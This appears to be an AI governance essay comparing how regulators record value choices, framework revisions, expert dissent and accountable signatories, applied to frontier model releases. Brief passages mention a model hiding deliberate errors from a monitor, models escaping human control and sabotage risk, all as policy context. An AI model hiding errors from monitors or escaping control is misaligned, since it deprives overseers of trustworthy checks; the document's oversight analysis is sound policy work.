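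This would make the reasoning explicit without implying that the estimate is accurate, but it wouldn't stop a company from choosing optimistic assumptions. *Fragmented Transparency* (de Boer, Morvillo and Röttger-Wirtz, 2023) describes a partial remedy in European food law. Under a 2019 reform, businesses and laboratories must notify the EU's food safety agency of every study they commission to support an application, so that they can't quietly leave out unfavourable ones. A regulator could likewise require AI developers to register their important tests and pass marks before running them. A developer might still choose an easy test, but it couldn't run ten and report only the best result without leaving a record of the others.

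Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds. In the meantime, they encourage companies to start experimenting with them.

### A public list of value choices

Maria Federica Martino Lena is more sceptical that regulators can set fixed standards while the technology is changing so quickly. In November 2026, Martino Lena proposed that the EU's AI Office instead specify exactly which choices developers must justify, without prescribing what those choices should be. Existing rules let developers decide which choices are relevant and how to describe them, so a company can comply while disclosing very little.

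Under the proposal, the Office would begin by drawing up a public taxonomy of the points in a model's lifecycle at which somebody has to make a value judgement. It could follow the stages of the Code of Practice, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. The Office wouldn't need to wait for developers to supply the entries, because public documents already contain examples, including the scoring of refusals, the decision to release Astra despite its reduced monitorability, and Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute. A few days after that last decision became an issue, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedded outside evaluators. Martino Lena accepts that both the withholding and the commitment may have been made in good faith, but argues that safety shouldn't depend on a company happening to use its discretion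 well.

Each developer would then explain the principles behind its own decisions on the Office's list. OpenAI, for example, might write that it scores refusals as correct answers because it considers a missed danger worse than a false alarm, and that this rule put Astra over the threshold on one test. The next developer would have to explain how it scores refusals for its own model. It could still choose a different rule, but it couldn't present that rule as a technical detail.

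The Office could then compare the answers over time and between companies, identify consistent outliers, and challenge their reasons. If five developers treated refusals as possible signs of danger and a sixth treated them as proof of safety, the sixth would need to explain why.

A company could treat the list as a box-ticking exercise, writing "we took a conservative approach" beside every item and telling readers nothing. De Boer and colleagues warn that transparency about technical risks can become a performance unless non-experts can understand what regulators disclose. For an entry to be useful, the developer would therefore have to name the alternatives it rejected and, where possible, show how they would have changed the result. Checking such entries takes skilled staff, and the AI Office doesn't have many. The list would also need regular revision, since a choice that isn't on it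 could easily pass as technical.

Developers have a better objection when an explanation would help attackers. But the reasons for a standard are usually much less dangerous than the details of a test. A company can explain why it tolerates a 5% failure rate in a safeguard without publishing the prompts that defeat it. If even the failure rate would help an attacker, the company can give the full entry to the AI Office and a shorter one to the public. But someone other than the company should decide what to remove. De Boer and colleagues note that in European regulation of food and medicines, the owners of scientific studies have had substantial control over what agencies disclose about those studies.

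### Changes to the standard

Whoever owns a public standard also has to disclose any changes to it. In September 2026 Zhu published the first systematic measurement of how often developers leave such changes out of their own accounts. The study covers the twelve developers that have published safety frameworks since the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Seven had at least two versions to compare, and Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

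A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act or how binding it was. Zhu then checked whether someone reading only the developer's changelog or announcement would learn that the specific commitment had changed, and in which direction. Four of the pairs, all from xAI, had no changelog or announcement. The other eight contained 392 material changes. Developers fully identified 140 of them, mentioned 134 only in general terms or without their direction, and left out 118. Zhu's headline figure of 64% "silent" changes combines the last two groups. Developers left out 30% of the changes altogether.

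Most of the changes made the frameworks weaker. Of the 306 changes to existing commitments in all twelve pairs, 230 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Where the developer published an account of the revision, 70% of these changes were silent in the broader sense, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For example, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards, and Anthropic's account didn't mention the change.

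The exact percentages are uncertain. Claude models did most of the initial coding, Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no second person coded the changes independently. Two other models that checked a sample often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was fully or only partly announced, though their overall rates were within a few points of Zhu's. Counting changed sections instead of individual commitments lowers the headline figure from 64% to 49%. The study also doesn't establish that anyone meant to hide anything. People who write a changelog may remember the main themes of a revision and overlook the smaller changes, although this alone wouldn't explain why they overlook weaker commitments more often.

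Existing law lets a developer loosen its framework without listing the rules it loosened. California requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the EU's Code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A developer could satisfy either with a paragraph about making its rules "less prescriptive". Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and state whether it loosens or tightens the rules, in a form that readers can check against the text.

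Anthropic already comes close to this for some revisions by publishing a redline, a copy of the document with every change marked. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced in full, the redline showed all five material changes, while the written summaries omitted two. Zhu suggests that a redline would satisfy the proposed duty, but with a redline alone, readers could miss a weakened threshold among hundreds of minor edits. The developer should also have to list the material changes and state whether each one makes the standard stricter or looser.

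## How regulators record disagreement among experts

When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986, two commissioners attached their own views, so readers could see that the commission was divided. OpenAI reported in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and that the leadership found the safeguards sufficient. Readers can't tell from this whether the group was unanimous or divided. Anyone relying on the verdict would want to know about any disagreement and what it concerned, because some disagreements call for more research and others for a decision.

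### Facts, methods and standards

Experts who disagree about a model may disagree about a fact, a method or the standard. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra refused or only partly answered 16 of 60 questions about making biological weapons. Two evaluators might disagree about a fact, such as whether the model knows those 16 answers. If they agree that it does, they might still disagree about the method, because one doubts that a multiple-choice test can show how much the model would help a novice in a laboratory. Or they might agree on the size of the risk but disagree about the standard, which determines whether the risk is low enough to release the model.

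Further tests can often settle a dispute about facts. A dispute about methods may end if the evaluators try both methods and get the same result. A dispute about the standard needs a decision from somebody with the authority to make it, because no test will settle it. If a record says only that "experts disagreed", readers can't tell which remedy to ask for. A company could then describe a dispute about acceptable risk as scientific uncertainty and commission another study, or a critic who had lost an argument about the data could call it a difference of values.

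The categories overlap, most awkwardly when experts disagree about how much evidence is enough. If Rudner is right, how much is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, so a disagreement that seems to be about method may also be about values.

### The FDA's files

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation 21 CFR 10.70, which FindLaw reproduces, sets rules for recording staff dissent on every significant decision the agency makes. The file on a decision must contain the recommendations of the employees who handled the matter, including significant differences of opinion and how the agency resolved them. Anyone who works or has worked on the matter may add a signed memorandum with their own view. Nobody may alter or remove a finished document, and any revision must go into a new one. A manager who overrules a reviewer therefore can't edit the review to match the decision.

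FDA's *Equal Voice* (2025) sets out a longer procedure for the agency's drug centre. It asks staff to seek "alignment", meaning general support for a decision, which people can give even if they would have decided differently. This is sensible, since an agency that needed unanimity would decide very little, but a record of alignment doesn't show that everyone agreed with the decision. When staff can't align, they first try to resolve the matter informally and can then appeal to higher levels of management.

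An employee who formally appeals writes a dispute statement describing the position they disagree with, the changes they want and their reasons. They sign and date it, and it goes into the file unaltered. The official who decides the appeal must write a memorandum defending the decision and document the differing opinions. Even without an appeal, the decision-maker's memorandum should cover the main issues, the reasoning and how any differences of opinion affected it.

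The employee can't use new information in an appeal, and the centre treats a new analysis of old data as new information. Both sides therefore argue from the same file, so a reader can rule out that one of them had seen more evidence. But a statistician whose objection is a new calculation has to return to the official whose decision they dispute.

For urgent and very serious cases, employees can appeal directly to the centre's director, who appoints someone to lead a small review panel. One member comes from a list that the employee may supply. The panel has up to 35 business days to make a recommendation, and if its members disagree, its report should reflect their different opinions. The employee must also describe the nature of the disagreement, and the procedure gives "interpretation of data, methodology, judgment" as examples.

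These categories roughly match facts, methods and standards. "Judgment" is somewhat loose, since it could cover both a hunch about the data and a view on how much risk patients should bear. Still, the employee has to say what kind of dispute it is before anybody tries to resolve it. Ordinary appeals don't require this, although it would add only a sentence or two to a dispute statement.

Some dissent may never reach the decision-maker. Each discipline, such as statistics or toxicology, chooses representatives, who must check with their managers that their views are consistent with the discipline's policies. A statistician who disagrees with the other statisticians can appeal within that chain of management, but this takes some courage. According to the procedure, staff may be reluctant to contradict their leaders, and it forbids retaliation against those who do.

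Outsiders see only part of these files. Ulrich and Lurie (2025), in *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA*, explain that the agency posts a package of documents for each product it approves. Since 2025 it has also released the letters that tell companies why it rejected a drug, but not the equivalent letters for medical devices or veterinary drugs. A rejection letter gives the agency's reasons but doesn't necessarily show how its staff argued. The public is therefore more likely to learn about reviewers who opposed an approval, as with the muscular dystrophy drug eteplirsen, than about reviewers who opposed a rejection, which could make the agency look more reckless than it is.

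People who have advised the FDA want it to explain its decisions better. The Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm* draws on interviews with 30 current and former members of the agency's advisory committees. One of them, asking for openness about why leaders overrule staff, said, "These are not decisions about evidence only. Ever." If so, a memorandum that cites only evidence omits some of the reasons for the decision.

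### Votes by outside advisers

The FDA's advisory committees consist mostly of outside experts, and by law they generally meet in public. They often vote on whether the agency should approve a drug, but the agency doesn't have to follow the vote. Two studies have counted how often the agency disagrees with its committees, and they seem to contradict each other about whether it is more often stricter or more lenient than they are.

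*When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports on an earlier study by Audrey Zhang and colleagues in the *Milbank Quarterly*, which examined 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 and found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went against its advisory committees 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases (62 of 83), the FDA was stricter than its advisers. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined meetings from 2010 to 2021 and found disagreement in 12% of the votes that could be compared. When the FDA disagreed, it was usually more lenient, approving drugs that the committee had voted against.

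The two studies cover different years, but most of the contradiction seems to come from how long after the vote the researchers checked what the agency had done. In the earlier study, they checked after one year. Daval and colleagues give figures for new drugs at one year and again in November 2022, often many years after the vote.

| When measured | Not approved after a favourable vote | Approved after an unfavourable vote |
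|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 22 of 149 | 8 of 66 |
| November 2022 | 5 of 147 | 20 of 60 |

After one year the FDA looks stricter than its advisers, but by November 2022 it looks more lenient. The totals shrink because the later count leaves out votes that a second vote replaced. Both counts are correct, but someone who cited only one could start an argument about whether the FDA is too cautious when the real disagreement was about when to count.

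An approval after an unfavourable vote doesn't necessarily overrule the committee. Half of these approvals came more than 700 days after the vote, by which time the company might have produced better evidence. For six drugs, the agency held a second meeting, and each time the committee voted in favour. But usually the agency approved the drug without a second meeting, so nobody can know whether the advisers would still have objected. A later review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, interprets skipping the second meeting as a way of avoiding outside scrutiny before a controversial reversal. That may be true, but the voting figures don't establish a motive, and the agency may also have skipped the meeting because convening a committee is slow and expensive.

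The agency was least strict about drugs already on the market. The earlier study included 27 meetings about safety measures, such as new warnings. At 12 of them, the committee recommended action that the agency didn't take within a year. In the later study, which had a longer follow-up, 23 of 26 decisions on safety matched the committee's vote, so the agency may often have acted late rather than not at all.

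A vote shows how many members disagreed but not why. Zhang told Brennan that reducing each meeting to a single vote loses some of the discussion, including members' hesitations about their own votes. The committee voted 8 to 5 to delay approval of selinexor, a cancer drug, until a further trial had reported, but the agency approved it without waiting. The tally does not show whether the members who voted for delay doubted that the drug worked, or thought it probably did but considered the side effects too serious to accept on the evidence so far.

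An agency and its advisers sometimes answer different questions. Ten of the eleven advisers who considered aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, said that the data didn't adequately support its effectiveness. The FDA then granted it accelerated approval, which accepts a change in a biological marker if the change is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. This was a different standard from the one the advisers had applied, so the disagreement wasn't only about the trials. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a third of the committee resigned. The Federation also cites a survey of more than 400 advisory committee members, 94% of whom wanted the FDA to have a process for explaining why it rejects a recommendation.

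The number of such public disagreements also depends on how often the agency asks for advice. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 but 18 each in 2020 and 2021. Its rate of agreement with its advisers stayed high throughout, and *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* puts it at 85.2% for those years. An agency that consults its advisers half as often will publicly overrule them about half as often, even if its decisions are no closer to their views.

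### Bisphenol A

European Union law requires the committees of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to try to reach a scientific consensus when they give advice on medicines. If they fail, their opinion must include the positions and reasons of both the majority and the minority. Readers can therefore learn from the opinion itself why some members objected, though the minority decides how clearly to separate doubts about the data from doubts about whether the benefits justify the risks.

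When the EMA and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) substantially disagree on a scientific issue, they must work together to resolve it. If they can't, they must write a joint document for the European Commission that explains the contested issues and identifies the uncertainties in the data. This document must be made public. National bodies that disagree with EFSA have a similar duty.

This duty produced two joint reports on bisphenol A, a chemical in hard plastics and the linings of food cans. In 2015 EFSA set a temporary limit on how much people could safely consume daily over a lifetime. It replaced this limit in 2023 after reviewing more than 800 studies, according to AgencyIQ's *EFSA’s novel BPA assessment approach defended amid national regulatory dissent*. The EMA and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) both rejected the new limit, and the BfR calculated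 its own.

| Assessment | Daily limit per kilogram of body weight | Limit for an adult weighing 70 kg |
|---|---|---|
| EFSA, 2015 | 4 micrograms | 280 micrograms |
| BfR, 2023 | 0.2 micrograms | 14 micrograms |
| EFSA, 2023 | 0.2 nanograms | 0.014 micrograms |

EFSA's new limit was 20,000 times lower than its old one and 1,000 times lower than the German one. Based on older dietary data, average consumers of all ages would exceed the new EFSA limit by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The same intake would be roughly at or below the German limit. Whether most people's intake is considered too high therefore depends on which limit is used.

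EFSA based its calculation on a study in which pregnant mice drank water containing bisphenol A. Their offspring had a higher percentage of Th17 cells, which are immune cells involved in inflammation. EFSA converted a cautious estimate of the dose that raised this percentage by 40% into an equivalent human dose of 8.2 nanograms per kilogram. It divided this by 50 to allow for differences between mice and people, differences among people, and other uncertainties, and rounded the result, 0.164, to 0.2.

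In their joint report (EMA 2023), the EMA and EFSA disagree about whether an increase in Th17 cells counts as harm, though the EMA doesn't dispute that the increase occurred. The EMA wants direct evidence, from the studies themselves, that such a change leads to illness. EFSA accepts a wider range of evidence, including the role of Th17 cells in psoriasis and asthma, although it agrees that nobody has shown a direct causal link between these cells and the kind of allergy under discussion. They also disagreed about a large American research programme that found no damage to the immune system at low doses. EFSA pointed out that the programme hadn't looked at Th17 cells in mice, and the EMA replied that the effects seen in mice hadn't appeared in rats.

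In its *Supplementary statement to the COT's position paper on bisphenol A (BPA)* (June 2026), Britain's Committee on Toxicity explained why EFSA and Germany's BfR had set different limits for BPA. It found that both bodies used the same human data to convert animal doses into human ones but combined these data with different animal studies, so their conversion factors differed about a hundredfold. The gap between the limits grew to a thousandfold partly because EFSA applied fixed safety factors to account for uncertainty, while the BfR used ranges of probable values. The BfR had also started from a different harm, reduced sperm counts in rats.

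This is an excellent record of facts and methods. A reader who doesn't know toxicology can find out which observations both sides accept and which steps in the calculation produce the different answers. A simple statement that the agencies "differ on the safety of bisphenol A" would have hidden all of this. Such a statement can also mislead, as an earlier dispute shows, because two agencies may have answered different questions. When a French agency published a report on the chemical's effects, EFSA explained that the French had only identified possible hazards, whereas EFSA had assessed the whole risk, as FoodBev reported.

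The joint report is less helpful about the standard. It names two main disagreements, over how to calculate a safe level and over what counts as "sufficient scientific evidence" that the changes in animals lead to harm in people. The agencies attribute these to differences in their guidelines, purposes and definitions. But how much evidence is sufficient also depends on the consequences of a mistake, and the report doesn't compare the consequences of restricting a harmless chemical with those of permitting a harmful one. The EMA deals with traces that leak into medicines from containers and equipment, while EFSA deals with what whole populations eat. A medicines regulator might reasonably worry more about a false alarm, which could deprive patients of a useful product. The British committee gave a related reason for setting the EMA's assessment aside, namely that the EMA weighs risks against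 benefits to patients.

The BfR came closer to stating its standard. It designed its limit to protect 99% of the population, with 95% confidence. Someone who thinks 1% is too many people to leave out of that protection can object to the number without knowing any toxicology. The British committee adopted the German limit, which it considered cautious but not unnecessarily so. The US FDA reviewed four studies, including the two the BfR had relied on, and saw no reason to change its much less restrictive position.

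In December 2024 the EU adopted a ban on bisphenol A in materials that touch food, although its agencies still disagreed about the science. It gave most of industry 18 months to adapt. The record of the dispute remains available to anyone who wants to reopen the question.

### Dissent in nuclear regulation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long let its employees file "differing professional opinions." A small panel that includes someone the employee suggested reviews the opinion, a senior manager decides on it in writing, and the employee can appeal. When the case is over, the employee can ask the agency to publish the documents, so the decision to publicize the disagreement rests largely with the person who has the most to lose from publicity.

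In 2013 Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure to argue that the plant shouldn't keep running until its operator had dealt with new research on nearby faults. He said an earthquake on these faults could shake the plant harder than one of its licence limits allowed. The agency rejected his opinion in 2014, saying the shaking would not exceed that of a stronger earthquake the plant had already been assessed against.

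Both sides could accept the same estimate of how hard the ground might shake. They disagreed about which earthquake should be the standard for judging the plant, and outsiders could see this because the documents were public. A headline alone, saying that an inspector thought the plant unsafe, would have suggested a dispute about geology.

### Speaking for the record

People may say less, or say something different, when they know others will read their words. The best-known evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates. Its members had long believed that nobody kept a full record of their meetings. In 1993 they learned that the staff had kept transcripts, and under pressure from Congress the Federal Reserve agreed to publish them about five years after each meeting.

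*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, 2018) used software that sorts speech into topics to compare the meetings before and after this discovery. In theory, members might prepare better because others would judge them, or they might avoid saying anything unusual. Newer members were expected to react more strongly because they still had reputations to make.

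The study found that newer members brought more figures to the discussion of the economy and covered more subjects, but it also found signs of conformity when the committee discussed what to do about interest rates. To see which effect mattered more, the researchers measured how much each member influenced what others talked about later. They concluded that the benefit of better preparation probably outweighed the loss from conformity.

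This is encouraging for advocates of openness, but influencing a conversation doesn't necessarily improve the decision. The members were also senior officials who faced publication only after five years. A junior reviewer whose manager will read a dissent next week is in a weaker position, as is an external evaluator who hopes a company will renew its access for the next model.

The signs of conformity appeared in the part of the meeting that comes closest to setting a standard. If the same thing happened in AI, a public transcript might contain many careful remarks about test scores but fewer candid ones about how much risk to accept. Experts could avoid part of this problem by writing down their views separately before the meeting, so that they do so before hearing the chair's opinion.

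Another remedy is to publish the reasons for a dissent without the expert's name. Readers can still see whether the disagreement concerns a fact, a method or the standard, and an expert with an unpopular view has less to fear. But readers can't check whether the dissenter has a financial interest, and in a group of three everybody will guess who dissented. Delaying publication also protects experts, though five years would be far too long for AI, where a company may replace a model within months. A record published with the release decision, or shortly afterwards, would still be useful to people who want to question that decision.

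### Disagreement about frontier AI

External evaluators already publish some disagreements with developers. In October 2025 METR, the nonprofit that now has staff working inside Anthropic, reviewed the company's pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. METR agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk was very low but not completely negligible, but disagreed with parts of the argument for it. Readers learn more from seeing these reservations alongside the agreement than they would from a simple endorsement. However, METR's agreement about the size of the risk doesn't settle whether anybody should accept that risk.

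The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, reported that some experts considered it implausible that people would lose control of AI, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but worth attention because it would be so severe. The first two groups disagree about the probability. The third group also takes a position on the standard, which is that a severe enough catastrophe deserves attention even if it is fairly unlikely. Someone who considers loss of control implausible might still accept that standard.

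The European Commission has a more formal source of advice, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts that it appointed in June 2026. The panel advises the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. An alert allows the Commission to use its enforcement powers on the developer (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). Outsiders therefore have good reason to want to know how far the experts agreed on it.

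The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the EU's scientific panel on AI, requires publication of the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but doesn't require them to include minority views. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, which is 31 if all 60 seats are filled. If 28 members voted to send one, it would fail, and the regulation wouldn't require anyone to disclose that nearly half the panel had supported it.

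A minority can still help the panel seek more evidence. With the support of a third of the members, the expert leading a task can ask the AI Office to have the Commission demand documents from a developer. Those 28 members could therefore support such a request, provided they needed the documents for one of the panel's tasks, and the Office would have to give reasons if it refused. This helps when the panel disagrees about facts, but not when members accept the evidence and think the developer tolerates too much risk.

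The panel's rules of procedure could fill the gap. The regulation requires them to cover voting, including a "silence procedure", under which a proposal normally passes unless somebody objects by a deadline. This saves time, but nobody can tell from the record whether a silent member agreed or was too busy to respond. The panel adopts its rules by simple majority, but only if the secretariat has proposed them and agrees to them. The AI Office runs the secretariat together with the Commission's research centre, so it both receives the panel's advice and has a say in whether that advice records dissent. The Office may not misuse this influence, but it has to defend its decisions and will usually find unanimous advice more convenient.

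The Commission did relax one rule during drafting. An earlier draft required more than a simple majority for an alert, which the Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) argued could suppress important warnings. The final regulation requires only a simple majority. The institute also asked the Commission to publish alerts without naming the model or the company, and to publish a summary of how the AI Office decided to respond to each one. The regulation requires neither, and its list of documents to publish doesn't mention alerts.

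The panel has had little time to show how it handles disagreement. According to the European Commission, it held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models that had escaped human control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself. It then contributed to the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the recent incidents. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that on 23 November members were still working out the scope of their first projects. The panel could therefore adopt a rule on dissent before it has to write a controversial opinion.

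Such a rule could simply require the opinion to state, for each remaining disagreement, what both sides accept, what evidence would change either side's mind, and what they would still disagree about if they had it. Suppose the panel had to advise on Astra's reduced monitorability. All members might accept that the monitor missed most of Astra's deliberate errors in OpenAI's test. Some might worry only if Astra hid errors without being told to. Others might think that even a small chance of such behaviour was too much for a model with Astra's abilities, whatever the next test found. The AI Office could order more tests to answer the first group, but to answer the second it would have to decide whether that risk was acceptable.

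## Naming the person who decides

If the AI Office had to decide whether Astra's reduced monitorability was acceptable, dozens of people might shape the answer, from the engineers who chose the tests to the lawyers who edited the draft. Afterwards it could be hard to find anyone who had decided. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a policy in different ways, it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it.

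The same thing can happen inside an AI company. Suppose one team writes a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, another team sets the threshold, an outside group runs the test and an executive approves the release. A year later, a criminal uses the model to make a toxin. All four parties could truthfully offer an excuse. The test's writers never meant it to cover toxins, the people who set the threshold assumed it did, the outside group followed its instructions, and the executive saw a score below the threshold.

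The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish two versions of the problem. Responsibility is fragmented if different people are responsible for different features of the outcome, and there is a void if nobody is responsible for the outcome. The release in this example involves both, because each person is responsible for part of it but nobody decided that passing this particular test made the model safe enough.

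One response is to blame the company as a whole. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, accepts that organisations should sometimes pay fines, but objects to stopping there because that either blames all their members equally or excuses them all. The leader can instead accept "full responsibility", but Thompson thinks this ritual often does the leader little harm and ends the search for whoever made the mistake. OpenAI's statement that its leadership found Astra's safeguards sufficient narrows the search to a small group without identifying anyone in it.

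Asking a narrower question helps to identify who is responsible. Perhaps no individual caused the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but particular supervisors ignored warnings about particular equipment. Thompson criticises the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for describing failures without agents, as in "information was not shared". A reader could not tell from that sentence whose jobs to redesign. Thompson admits that the remedy is ironic, because it creates more hands, but with precisely defined responsibilities.

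A precise definition of responsibility for an evaluation standard has to separate choosing the standard, such as setting a limit of 31%, from applying it, such as judging that a score of 28% is below that limit. Measure 8.1 of the EU's Code of Practice instead separates managing a risk from overseeing it, so a company could follow the measure without recording who chose the limit.

### The FDA's rule on signatures

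The US Food and Drug Administration's drug centre must designate one person with authority to make each regulatory or policy decision, often the person who signs it. Under the FDA procedure, staff should first define the question if it isn't obvious who should decide, and everyone involved should have the same understanding of who will answer it.

When an employee formally appeals, the case goes to the official one level above the original decision-maker. According to the procedure, that official "should also become the signatory authority" on the underlying decision. Without this rule, a division director who wanted to reject a drug might have to sign its approval after a superior overruled them on appeal, and anyone reading the file later would send their questions to the person who had opposed the approval.

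The official who signs is mostly accountable for applying a standard, because Congress wrote the legal tests for approving drugs. But the procedure also covers policy decisions, so the same rule can identify the person who chose how strictly the agency interprets those tests. In practice, applying the tests and choosing how strictly to interpret them are sometimes hard to separate, as the FDA found with eteplirsen.

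### Eteplirsen

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy can't make enough dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. Most need a wheelchair by their teens and die young. Sarepta's drug eteplirsen helps some patients produce a shortened form of the protein. The drug's main trial had only 12 boys, whom the company compared with untreated boys from earlier records.

The FDA's outside advisers met on 25 April 2016, in front of many patients and their families. They voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that this comparison didn't provide substantial evidence that the drug worked. Accelerated approval required only that the drug's effect on dystrophin be reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and the advisers voted 7 to 6 that it wasn't.

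The agency then obtained muscle samples from 12 boys in another trial. After 48 weeks of treatment, their average dystrophin level had risen from 0.16% to 0.44% of normal. The review team thought such a small increase was unlikely to help. Ellis Unger, who ran the office responsible for the review, intended to reject the application. Janet Woodcock, the director of the drug centre, disagreed, and in July she wrote a memorandum explaining why she would grant accelerated approval.

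Unger appealed, warning that approval would give families false hope in a "scientifically elegant placebo". A review board led by the FDA's acting chief scientist, Luciana Borio, examined the dispute and reported to the commissioner, Robert Califf. On 16 September, Califf deferred to Woodcock's judgement and authority. The FDA approved the drug three days later and required Sarepta to run a further trial to confirm that it worked.

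The agency published the staff reviews, Woodcock's memorandum, Unger's appeal, the board's report and Califf's decision. The Federation of American Scientists treats the approval as an early case in a pattern of leaders overruling their scientists. The documents show more specifically that both sides accepted that the drug raised dystrophin slightly, but disagreed about how large a rise made a benefit "reasonably likely". Congress had written those words without attaching a number, so Woodcock was both applying the law and choosing how much evidence was enough.

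Woodcock also made an argument that wasn't about the evidence. According to the board's report, she warned that without approval Sarepta would lack the money to continue studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. Whether this consideration was humane or improper, critics knew it was hers and could answer it. If the FDA had announced only that "the agency" found the data sufficient, critics would have gone on arguing about dystrophin.

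### Matching the signature to the risk

The US military requires somebody to accept the remaining risk of a weapon or vehicle before anyone uses it. Under its safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, engineers rate each hazard by how severe an accident would be and how probable it is. A matrix converts the two ratings into one of four risk levels, and Defense Department policy specifies which official must accept the risk at each level.

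| Level | Example of a hazard at this level | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| High | A fatal accident is likely at some time in the life of the item | The service's top acquisition official |
| Serious | A fatal accident is unlikely but possible | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
| Medium | A fatal accident is so unlikely that one can assume it may not happen | The programme manager |
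| Low | A minor injury, with no lost working day, is likely at some time | The programme manager |

For serious and high risks, a representative of the equipment's users must also formally agree. Each acceptance is valid only for a given configuration, set of operating conditions and environment, and someone must accept the risk again if it rises. An AI company with a similar rule would need a new signature when it gave a model access to customers' email, even if the model hadn't changed.

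The official is accountable for accepting a particular risk, and the department is accountable for the matrix. A programme that wants a different matrix needs formal approval. But the matrix only determines who decides, and sets no level of risk that is too high for anyone to accept. The acquisition official who signs for a high risk therefore has to judge what is tolerable in that case, and in doing so chooses part of the standard.

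The weak point is the rating, because a programme manager who does not want to take a hazard to a superior has a reason to hope that engineers will rate it "medium". AI companies would have the same incentive if a "Critical" rating sent the decision to the board and a "High" one left it with the chief executive. Someone outside the project should therefore check the rating, as the UK's AI Security Institute did when its tests supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra.

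### Overruling an objection in writing

The top civil servant in a British government department is usually its "accounting officer", who answers personally to Parliament for how the department uses public money. The 2025 edition of HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* sets four tests for spending: regularity (it has legal and parliamentary authority), propriety, value for money, and feasibility.

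If a minister's proposal fails one of these tests, the official first looks for a way to change it. If the minister still wants to go ahead, the official must ask for a written direction and specify which test the proposal fails. Once the minister gives the direction, the official carries it out "without further ado". The official also sends the papers to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee and the head of the National Audit Office, and publishes the request and the direction unless the public interest requires secrecy. According to the Institute for Government, a British think tank, the minister then bears responsibility for the decision.

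In June 2015, for example, the top official at the Cabinet Office doubted that a £3 million grant to Kids Company, a children's charity, would be good value, but ministers directed the official to pay it. The Institute for Government noted that ministers issued the direction on 29 June and the government published it on 16 July. The charity closed in early August. Because the direction was public, anyone could look up who had doubted the grant's value and who had ordered it anyway.

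Of the four devices, this one separates the two jobs most clearly. The official is accountable for applying the Treasury's tests, and the minister is accountable for deciding that something else matters more in this case. That decision is a choice about the standard, but it doesn't change the tests for the next proposal. A ministerial direction doesn't make improper spending proper, and it gives no protection if a court finds the action unlawful.

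A developer could copy the procedure fairly easily. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group thought that a model's safeguards fell short, the chief executive could still release the model, but would have to order the release in writing. The AI Office would receive both the objection and the order, so it could tell whether the group had supported or opposed a release.

The obvious gap is that some directions can be kept secret. When a member of Parliament asked whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, the Treasury replied in March 2026 that it doesn't publish information about them (Parallel Parliament, *Ministerial Powers*, 2026). But the Treasury's rules require officials to send confidential directions to the same parliamentary committee and auditor, and to explain when publication is likely. Details of a model's weaknesses might justify similar treatment.

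### Written responsibilities for bankers

After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior British bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to committee decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, is meant to prevent this. Regulators specify the senior roles and must approve the people who fill them. The bank writes a statement of each person's responsibilities and draws up a map of how those responsibilities fit together across the firm. A regulator can then look up who was in charge of whatever went wrong.

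The regulator can find that person guilty only if it shows that they failed to take the steps someone in their position could reasonably have taken. The government dropped an earlier plan that would have made managers prove their innocence.

Senior managers at a bank mostly answer for applying standards that regulators and the bank's board have chosen. But a statement of responsibilities can cover writing a policy as well as carrying it out, and the map showing who is responsible for what may be the most useful part for AI. A developer that had to draw one would need a name beside "sets the threshold for biological risk" and another beside "decides how to score refusals". If the second line were blank, the company would learn that someone had made that safety decision without being assigned to it.

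### Evidence that names change decisions

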